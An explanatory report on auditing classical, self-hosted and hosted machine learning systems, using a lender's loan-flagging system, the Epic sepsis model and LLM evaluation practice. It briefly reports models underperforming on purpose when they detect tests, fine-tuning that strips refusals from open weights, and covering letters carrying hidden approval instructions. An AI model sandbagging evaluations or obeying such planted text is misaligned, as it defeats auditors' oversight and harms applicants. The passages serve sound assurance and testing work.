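# Assurance and auditing of hosted, self-hosted and classical machine learning systems

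## What is assurance, and how do the three kinds of system differ?

Machine learning assurance means producing evidence that justifies a stated degree of confidence in a claim about a machine learning system. The claim can be about accuracy, fairness, security or any other property that someone relies on. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), over 524 companies work in the UK's AI assurance market, though firms that develop or deploy AI systems can also do the work themselves.

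The evidence an organisation can get depends a good deal on how it runs machine learning, and there are three main ways. It can train a classical model, meaning a model for one narrow prediction, such as a logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees. It can self-host an open-weight model, which means downloading a model whose trained parameters (the weights) the developer has released and running it on machines the organisation controls. Or it can use a hosted frontier model, one of the most capable models, through an interface to servers run by the developer or a cloud partner. The developer is the party that trained the model, the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or product, and the host is the party whose machines run it. One company can be all three.

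Suppose a lender wants to flag some loan applications for a person to review before it pays out any money. It could use any of the three kinds of system. With any of them, its managers will want to be able to state that the system misses few bad loans, and a regulator may want to see why they believe it.

### Claims, criteria and evidence

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary that the standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE publish jointly, defines a "claim" as a true-or-false statement that a precisely defined property stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A claim also limits how uncertain one may be that the property will do so.

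Nobody could show the claim "This system misses few bad loans" to be false, because "few", "bad" and "misses" have no fixed meaning. The lender might define a bad loan as one where the borrower falls 90 days behind within a year, and a miss as a bad loan that the system did not flag. The miss rate is then the number of misses divided by the number of all bad loans. The acceptance criterion could be a miss rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence, on personal loans over the next six months.

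The lender can now collect evidence by running the system on old applications whose outcomes it knows. Suppose these include 1,000 loans that went bad, and the system fails to flag 80 of them. The miss rate is 8%, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 6.5% to 9.8%, all of it under the limit. If the lender had only 100 bad loans on file and the system missed 8, the miss rate would still be 8%, but the interval would run from about 4% to 15%. The result would then not support the claim, because the interval extends above the limit.

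Even the larger sample is evidence about the past, while the claim is about the next six months. The lender therefore needs what ISO/IEC/IEEE call an assurance argument, the reasoning that leads from evidence and assumptions to the claim. Here the argument depends on the assumption that future applicants will resemble past ones. If they don't, the conclusion can be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. Finally, a system that flagged every application would have a miss rate of zero, so the lender needs a second claim about how many good loans the system flags.

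The run on old applications is an evaluation, a planned measurement of how a system behaves on chosen inputs or tasks. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure, such as a test, a log or a permission. One activity can be both. The run on old applications becomes a control once a miss rate above 10% blocks the system's release. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, defines a control more widely, as any measure that maintains or modifies risk. A note to the definition adds that controls may not always have the intended effect. For example, the lender's human review is a control, but it achieves nothing if tired reviewers approve whatever reaches them.

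An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by someone who did not build it. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) divide audits by who carries them out. The lender's own audit department does a first-party audit when it examines the flagging system. The lender does a second-party audit when it examines a supplier, as a customer with an interest in the result. Certification bodies and public authorities do third-party audits. The guidelines state that internal auditors should be independent of the function they examine where practicable, but that small organisations may not fully manage this.

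Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, write that a test produces observations of a system under particular conditions, whereas an audit has to judge whether the collected evidence is adequate for the claim, and state the scope and limits of that judgement. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when its pictures contain a set amount of random noise. Passing that test does not establish that the classifier copes with blur or fog. Similarly, a good miss rate among salaried applicants does not establish a good one among the self-employed, and the auditor has to notice if the sample contained hardly any self-employed applicants.

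### How each system turns an application into a flag

With boosted trees, each application is one row in a table, with columns such as income, existing debt, recent missed payments and the amount requested. A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests on those columns (is the debt more than 40% of income?), and every path through it ends in a number. The training program builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. For a new application *x*, the system adds up the numbers from all *K* trees and a constant *b*, then squeezes the sum into a probability:

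s(x) = b + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x)))

The result p(x) is the estimated probability that the loan goes bad, and the system flags the loan when p(x) reaches a threshold the lender has chosen. A lower threshold catches more bad loans but also flags more good ones. The output is always a number between 0 and 1, and the same row gives the same number every time.

The open-weight design works on the application documents themselves (payslips, bank statements and the applicant's covering letter). The lender's software combines written instructions, called the prompt, with the text of the documents and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token. The serving software picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats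 the process until the answer is complete. Because the output is text, it may be the single word "flag", a page of reasons, or something the prompt didn't request. Another piece of the lender's software has to convert that text into a yes or a no.

The result therefore depends on the whole configuration, which consists of the weights, prompt, filters, settings, serving software and hardware. Rewording one sentence of the prompt can change who gets flagged, much as moving the threshold does for the trees. In the self-hosted design, all of these parts are on the lender's servers, where its staff can inspect them and keep them fixed.

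A hosted frontier model produces its answer by the same kind of computation, token by token, but on the host's machines. The lender's software sends the prompt and documents over the network and receives text in return. The host may screen the request with a filter, add instructions or pass the request to a newer version of the model, and the lender may not see any of this. If the lender connects either language model to tools, such as ones that query a credit file or write to the applicant, the output includes actions as well as text.

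### Two separate differences

When a lender moves from boosted trees to a hosted frontier model, it no longer controls the model, and the model's output becomes open-ended. Discussions of AI assurance often confuse the effects of these two changes, so people blame "the cloud" for a difficulty caused by free text, or blame language models for one caused by a supplier that shares too little information.

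The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is drafting separate sets of security controls for predictive and generative AI, which it outlined for a January workshop (NIST, 2026). In the outline, the predictive set had two worked cases, forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants' résumés, and each covered both a model on the organisation's premises and a model in a third party's cloud. The project has further sets for AI agents and for developers. Its web page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the project still covers ordinary predictive models.

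Mixed cases show that the two differences are independent. For example, the lender might buy a credit score from a vendor. It sends an applicant's details over an interface and gets back a number, perhaps from a logistic regression, which is about as narrow as a model can be. The lender can measure the score's miss rate exactly as it would for its own trees. But it cannot read the coefficients, does not know whose records the vendor trained on, and may learn of a new version only when the vendor announces it.

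Another case is an open-weight model hosted on a third party's machines. Its output is as open-ended as it would be on the lender's own servers, and anyone can download the weights. However, the host chooses the serving software and may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change the answers. The lender can run the same weights itself and compare the outputs, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

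Cloud companies also resell some closed models. The lender signs its contract with the cloud company, which runs the model on its machines, while the developer decides what the weights are and when to retire them. An auditor may have to ask the developer about training and the cloud company about server logs, although the lender has a contract only with the cloud company.

The table shows who usually holds what. Contracts can shift the details, above all for logs.

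| Arrangement | Weights | Training data | Configuration | Logs | Power to change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees that the lender trained | Lender | Lender | Lender | Lender | Lender |
| Open-weight model on the lender's servers | Lender, and anyone else who downloads them | Developer | Lender | Lender | Lender |
| Hosted frontier model | Developer, sometimes also a cloud partner | Developer | Lender: prompts and some settings. Host: the rest | Lender: its own requests and replies. Host: server records | Host and developer, except for the lender's prompts |
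| Vendor's credit score | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, except for the lender's threshold | Lender: scores received. Vendor: the rest | Vendor |
| Open-weight model on a third party's machines | Host, and anyone else who downloads them | Developer | Lender: prompts and some settings. Host: the rest | Lender: its own requests and replies. Host: server records | Host, except for the lender's prompts |
| Closed model resold by a cloud company | Developer, with a running copy at the cloud company | Developer | Lender: prompts and some settings. Cloud company and developer: the rest | Lender: its own requests and replies. Cloud company: server records | Developer and cloud company, except for the lender's prompts |

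Training data follows a different pattern from the other columns. It stays with whoever trained the model, wherever the model runs, so a lender that self-hosts has the weights but knows little about the data used to train them. (If the lender trains the open-weight model further on its own records, it holds those records but not the developer's original data.) The power to change the system matters most for how long evidence remains valid. An open-weight model on the lender's servers stays the same until the lender's staff replace it, even if the developer releases a new version. A hosted model's provider can change it without any action by the lender, so a test result can become outdated overnight.

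Standards and research have been slow to address that last problem. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary expressly excludes the assurance of a service that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, such as a hosted model. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and put them to 128 practitioners, whose comments led to one additional requirement, on external components and supply-chain dependencies. This evidence is only suggestive, because the practitioners rated only the original 43, but it fits the pattern in the table that people who work with these systems depend on parts they do not control.

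The lender's role also changes, because it both develops and deploys its boosted trees but only deploys a model that it downloads or rents. Under the AI management standard, an organisation has to determine its role for each AI system, and ISO/IEC note that the requirements and controls that apply can depend on that role.

### Four kinds of access

How much an assessor can find out depends on what the holders let them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of access to the system itself and one to information about it.

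Black-box access lets an assessor only send inputs and see outputs, which is enough to run test sets and to try by hand to provoke failures. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that a language model assigned to its possible next tokens, which can guide a search for inputs that make the model fail. White-box access adds the parameters and internal computations. An assessor can then calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, study the model's inner workings, or train it further to check for dormant harmful abilities. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, code, staff and internal test results. Casper and colleagues class details of deployment as outside-the-box information, but deployment logs also record the running system, so an auditor who has logs as well as queries has a form of grey-box access.

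Outside-the-box access does not fit on a single scale with the other kinds of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically does not include the training data. An auditor could have every weight of a credit model and still not know that the developer had trained it only on homeowners.

The same paper argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, since it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. This evidence is unusually easy to get from a machine, because a program can put ten thousand invented applications through a model in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a human hiring manager. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is too strong for a hosted model, which the host may change the next day. Casper and colleagues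 do not dispute that queries are useful, but they object that queries find only what the assessor thinks to ask about, do not let an assessor examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and have proved unreliable for finding hidden triggers and other failures that ordinary test sets miss.

The lender has all of this access to boosted trees it built itself. It can trace any application through every tree, and it can go back to the records and the people behind the training data. For a self-hosted open-weight model, it has full white-box access, but its outside-the-box access is limited to what the developer has published. White-box access is also less useful here, because billions of weights can't be read as rules the way a tree's tests can. For a hosted frontier model, the lender normally has black-box access, plus its own request logs, token probabilities if the interface returns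 them, and whatever the developer publishes. It has much the same access to a vendor's credit score. When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the lender has white-box access to the copy it can download, but usually no more than black- or grey-box access to the copy that handles its applications.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that different auditors typically get: white-box for an organisation's internal teams, grey-box for trusted third-party auditors, grey- or white-box for regulators, and black-box for outside researchers and users. The entry for internal teams fits organisations that hold the model. When the lender's audit department examines a hosted model, it has little more access than an outside researcher with a paid account. Hiring a specialist does not by itself help, because the lender cannot hand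 over a hosted model's weights or training records. The UK government reports that assurance firms already name lack of access to information as a barrier, partly because the companies under audit worry about exposing their trade secrets.

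## How is each kind of system tested before use?

Most testing before use needs only black-box access, whether the system is the lender's own boosted trees, a self-hosted model or a hosted one. The lender compares the system's output with what it should have produced. This is easy when the output is a number and the lender already knows how the loan ended, but much harder when it is a page of reasons or a letter to an applicant.

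### Test data for a classical model

A model can do well on the records it learned from by memorising their quirks, so developers keep some records out of training. The training program fits the trees to a training set. The developer then uses a separate validation set to choose settings, such as the number of trees and the flagging threshold. The developer doesn't use the held-out test set until the end, because repeatedly adjusting the model to improve its test score would in effect train it on the test set.

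If the lender assigns loans to these sets at random, the test loans come from the same months as the training loans. But the lender will use the model on people who apply later, when interest rates or its advertising may have changed, so testing on later loans is more realistic. For example, it could train on loans from 2022 and 2023 and test on loans from 2024, all of which have had a year to go bad.

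The test must also use only information that the lender had on the day of the decision. Practitioners call the use of later information leakage. Suppose the table includes a column for calls from the collections department, which staff fill in once a borrower falls behind. The trees will rely heavily on that column and get an excellent test score, but the column is always empty for a new applicant.

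### The confusion matrix

Suppose the lender tests its trees on 10,000 past applications that led to loans. Of these loans, 500 went bad. The model flags 800 applications, and 350 of those are among the bad loans. A confusion matrix sorts all the cases by what the model did and what happened:

| | Loan went bad | Loan stayed good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 450 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 9,050 | 9,200 |
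| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Three measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of bad loans that the model flags: 350 / 500 = 70%.
- Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right: 350 / 800 ≈ 44%.
- Specificity is the share of good loans that the model leaves alone: 9,050 / 9,500 ≈ 95%.

The miss rate is whatever sensitivity leaves over, here 30%, so this model at this threshold fails the lender's 10% limit.

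Accuracy, the share of all cases a model gets right, is a poor measure of a model when bad loans are rare. This model is right in 9,400 of 10,000 cases, or 94%, while a system that never flagged anyone would be right in 95%.

Precision also depends on how common bad loans are. Suppose that next year only 250 loans in 10,000 go bad, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model then flags 175 bad loans and about 462 good ones, so its precision falls from 44% to 27%, even though the model and threshold are unchanged. A lender therefore learns little from another lender's precision figure unless their default rates are similar.

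### Ranking and calibration

All of the figures above depend on the threshold. To judge the scores themselves, analysts use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the share of good loans flagged, as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it has a simple meaning:

AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen bad loan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good loan

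An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every bad loan scores higher than every good one. The lender can use the AUC to compare two models before choosing a threshold, but its reviewers will see only the flags produced at the chosen threshold. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection, therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and precision at the alert thresholds clinicians would use, as well as the AUC.

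A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 20% of loans with a predicted risk of about 20% should go bad. To check this, the lender can sort the test loans into ten groups by score and compare the average prediction in each group with the share that went bad. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

A model can rank applicants well and still be badly calibrated. If a programming error halved every probability, the order of the applicants and the AUC would stay the same. But a loan with a stated risk of 10% would have an actual risk of 20%. If the lender also halved its threshold, it would still flag the same applicants, but interest rates based on the probabilities would be wrong.

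### Local tests of the Epic sepsis model

The lender can compute all of these figures for a credit score it buys, and a case from medicine shows why it should. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

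In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. They used 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults from December 2018 to October 2019, and gave no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

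University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that much of the gap came from a difference in definitions. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise and when. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

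University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, which measured how the timing of predictions affected the results. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to chance, when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was detecting clinicians' own suspicions from the tests and drugs they ordered, which is the same kind of leakage as the lender's collections column.

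The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

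Those results are out of date for many hospitals, because in 2022 Epic released a second version that uses boosted trees and that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site and broadly in line with Epic's own figures. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected, or give its nurses too many alerts. Precision at those thresholds was only 13% to 26%, and the researchers recommend that each hospital validate the model locally.

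In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently, scoring live patients without showing clinicians the scores, so that the predictions could not influence the treatment that would later count as the outcome. The team trained the model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the team used. The scores were not probabilities, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

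The lender would therefore ask the vendor how it defined a bad loan, then test the score on the lender's own recent loans, using its own definition and threshold. It could also run the score silently for a few months. That would quickly show how many applications the score flags, but the lender would have to wait a year to learn the miss rate.

### Why a language model needs more than one labelled test set

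The lender can test a language model's "flag" or "pass" decisions with the same confusion matrix and the same old loans. It should, because a persuasive explanation is of little use if the flags are worse than those of the boosted trees. But the matrix checks only that one word of the output, not whether the model misread a payslip, gave the reviewer a false reason or wrote something improper to the applicant. The input is also free text, so no collection of old applications covers everything an applicant might write.

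The lender therefore needs several task sets, each testing a particular claim. One could contain ordinary applications with known outcomes. Another could contain bank statements with missing pages or figures that contradict the payslip, to check whether the model detects these problems. A third could pair applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and a fourth could include covering letters with hidden instructions to approve the loan.

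Nine countries and the European Union have published joint advice on this kind of testing in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose any tasks, and to read the test items themselves where possible. A public benchmark, meaning a shared set of tasks with a scoring method, may be so easy that good and better models score alike. Its questions may also have been in a model's training data (contamination), so the network suggests keeping questions or answers private. In 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have been trained on, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

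The lender's own loan files are private, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on them. They are still an imperfect test, because the model's training data may include news from after the application date, such as the closure of a factory where many applicants worked. Loans made after the training data ends avoid this problem, if there are enough of them.

NIST has also drafted practices for benchmark tests of language models in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its main intended readers include developers, outside evaluators and deployers such as the lender. The draft acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every testing need. A model's score on 200 test items is also only an estimate of its score on all the similar items that could have been written. In tests of 22 hosted models on three benchmarks, NIST used a statistical model that estimates accuracy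 on this wider set of items, along with its uncertainty, and shows how hard each item is.

### Grading open-ended answers

A short program can grade a task that has one right answer, such as finding the monthly income on a payslip. An explanation of why an application needs review can be correctly worded in many ways, so someone has to judge it. Graders usually work from a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must and must not contain. The lender's rubric might require that every figure match the documents, that the stated reason be relevant to repayment, and that the text not mention the applicant's religion.

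Two careful people will still disagree on some answers, and the lender should measure how often. Suppose two loan officers each mark 200 explanations as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 150, both reject 20, and they disagree on 30, with each officer the stricter one in half of those. They agree 85% of the time, which looks good. But each of them accepts 82.5% of the explanations, and two people who accepted that share at random would agree 71% of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

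κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With a kappa of 0.48, the rubric is probably too vague, and the lender should clarify it before using the grades to judge any model.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a second language model to grade answers. It can mark thousands of answers in an hour and applies the same prompt to each. However, it may share the weaknesses of the model under test, such as misreading the same kind of bank statement. The international network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and to look for bias in the grader. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever is easy for a machine to score.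 For example, a lender that wants to know whether explanations are true could end up measuring whether they mention income.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors that Princeton researchers found in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. A model that solved a task with high confidence looked overconfident if the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every model's scores for predicting its own failures improved.

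### Repeated runs and tools

Boosted trees need only one test run per application, but a language model may flag an application in one run and pass it in the next. If it flags an application in 70% of runs, a single run will most likely produce a flag, and the lender won't see that the model passes the same application 30% of the time. With five runs, the chance that all five produce a flag is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the lender would probably notice the inconsistency.

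*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the effect for refusals of harmful requests. It compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with the majority result from 20 answers to the same prompt. Single answers matched that result 92.5% of the time, and the majority result from three answers matched it 95% of the time. The exact figures may not hold for larger or newer models, but a lender can run the same experiment on its own prompts in a day.

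Average accuracy can also hide how a system fails. If a system always fails on self-employed applicants, the lender can send those applicants to a person. The lender can't do this with a system that has the same average accuracy but fails on different applicants each time. The Princeton researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and repeated each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary, and newer models may do better.

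When a model has tools, the lender has to test what it does as well as what it writes. The lender can build a copy of its loan system with invented applicants, where the model can query credit files and send letters. After each run, a program checks the final state, such as whether the right applicant got the right letter, and a person or a grading model reads the record of steps. The steps matter because an agent can reach the right result after opening credit files it had no reason to see. In their records of τ-bench runs, the Princeton researchers found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final accuracy scores did not show. They also found that agents often coped with technical faults, such as a tool that timed out, but had trouble when someone worded the same request differently.

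### What a test without failures proves

Many claims about a language model are that something bad almost never happens, and a test may then find no failures at all. Suppose the lender checks 300 payslips and the model reads the income correctly on every one. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the error rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

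(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials this gives 0.99%, so the lender can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If it handles 1,000 applications a week, it could still get ten incomes wrong each week. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained in 1983 why zero events do not mean zero risk, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls their discussion seminal.

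Lower limits need many more trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a limit of 0.1% takes about 2,995 trials without an error. It adds that a system that reads financial documents can fail in several critical ways, such as giving the wrong amount, currency or account number. If the lender wants 95% confidence in five such limits at once, the simplest method is to test each at 99% confidence, which raises the number of error-free trials needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 459.

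The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the lender rewords 10 applications 30 times each, it has 300 outputs but far fewer than 300 independent trials. Published results often omit the details a reader would need to check these assumptions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how AI developers reported results at or near zero. One figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts. If a result is reported as 0% without the number of trials, some events may still have occurred, because 0.4% also rounds to 0%.

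In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how much a clean test, one that finds no harmful answers, should change one's beliefs about a model. The paper compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate with the hypothesis that the rate is half as high. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean test of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, which is very weak evidence. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean test of 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds of that hypothesis.

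A better attack can provide more evidence than a larger test set. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At the 0.1% rate, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much. But a team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate. This reasoning also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

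### Testing the whole deployment

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it. The lender should therefore test a hosted model with the lender's own prompt and settings, through the interface it will use in production and with the host's filters switched on. A filter might block a covering letter because the applicant mentions domestic violence as the reason for missed payments, and the lender would get an error message or a refusal even though the model could have handled the letter well. The lender should also test the software that turns the model's text into a yes or a no, since it could treat "I would not flag this" as a flag.

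The lender cannot answer these questions from the developer's published scores, because the developer used different prompts and tasks. The international network likewise asks for test conditions as close as practical to real use. Published scores can still help the lender decide which models to try.

A lender that hosts an open-weight model tests its own copy in the same way. A hosted service's filters do not come with the weights, so the lender has to choose, install and test any filters itself. If it trains the model further on its own loan records, it should repeat the safety tests, because even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. As with the other designs, the lender can rerun many of these tests once the system is in use.

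### Dangerous capabilities and modified open-weight models

Some tests measure how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biology or computer attacks. A lender has little reason to run these tests, and the developer or specialists usually do so. Unlike in the tests above, the evaluators try to get the model's best performance, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped.

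The developer of a hosted model can count refusals, filters and account bans as protection, since users cannot remove them. The developer of an open-weight model has to assess what the model could do after someone has modified it, because anyone who downloads it can strip out these protections. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that an assessment should include "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

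Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it tested how dangerous the larger model could become if an attacker modified it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a capable attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained a nearly final copy of the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with access to a command line. They compared the modified versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable hosted models, and with open-weight models from other developers.

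The training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the human experts, so testing only the released version would have been badly misleading. The modified model still scored below o3 on almost every internal biology test. Cybersecurity training made little difference, mainly because the model lacked general skills, such as managing its time and persisting with a task. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

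These findings deserve some weight because the test was demanding. It used OpenAI's best training methods and included some outside biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets or better tools might have drawn out more capability. Comparing the model with other open-weight models can also miss cumulative risk, since a series of releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot. The conclusion also dates from 2025, and attackers can apply any methods they develop later because OpenAI cannot recall the weights.

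Few developers seem to have followed the example. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release, although government institutes also test models they have downloaded. The paper adds that, besides training a model further, people can modify it by merging it with another model, deleting parts of it or storing its weights at lower precision. Researchers have found that each of these can weaken safety. Developers do not yet have a standard procedure for choosing which modifications to test.

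Developers could instead try to build models that resist harmful training. Independent testers have generally undone such defences within several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, although removing dangerous material from the original training data has held up better. Even if a defence survives thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why these defences erode as training continues, sets a useful standard for testing them. It lets the attacker choose the data, the method and the number of steps, and counts the defence as successful if the resulting model either still refuses harmful requests or has lost its general usefulness. A developer that tests for only a few hundred steps has not shown that its defence would survive longer training.

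## How can an assessor tell that the system in use is the one that was tested?

Anyone who relies on a test result has to check that the tested configuration is still the one running. A lender that holds the model's files can do this with methods software engineers have used for decades. If someone else runs the model, the lender has no files to check, and the alternatives are either weaker or depend on the host's cooperation.

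### Hashes, signatures and registries

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The lender can record the hash of its boosted trees on the day of the test. A year later, an auditor can compute the hash of the file on the live server and, if it matches the recorded one, conclude that the files are identical.

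The auditor also has to check that the live program loaded that file, because a server that started before the last update may still have the old trees in memory. If the serving software computes and logs the hash each time it loads a model, the auditor can check the log.

A hash does not show who made a file. If an attacker breaks into a download site and replaces both a model and the hash printed beside it, the two will still match. Digital signatures deal with this problem. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and gives out a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the publisher kept the key safe, that it trained the model on the data it described, or that the model has no hidden trigger.

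*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how ordinary software handles names and versions. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, identifies each saved version by a hash of its contents, so a hash always refers to the same version. Git's readable labels are less dependable. A branch moves forward with each new version, and a tag is meant to stay on one version, but someone can move or delete it. Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish open-weight models, keeps each model in a Git repository, so the lender may get different files if it downloads the current version of a model on two different days. It should therefore record the hash of the version it tested.

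Organisations with more than a few models usually keep a model registry, a database with an entry for each version. An entry typically contains the hash, the training code and data, the test results, who approved the version, and whether it is in production. The lender can set its serving software to refuse any file whose hash lacks an approval in the registry. The effectiveness of this control depends on how well the lender restricts who can edit the registry.

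### Feature code and thresholds

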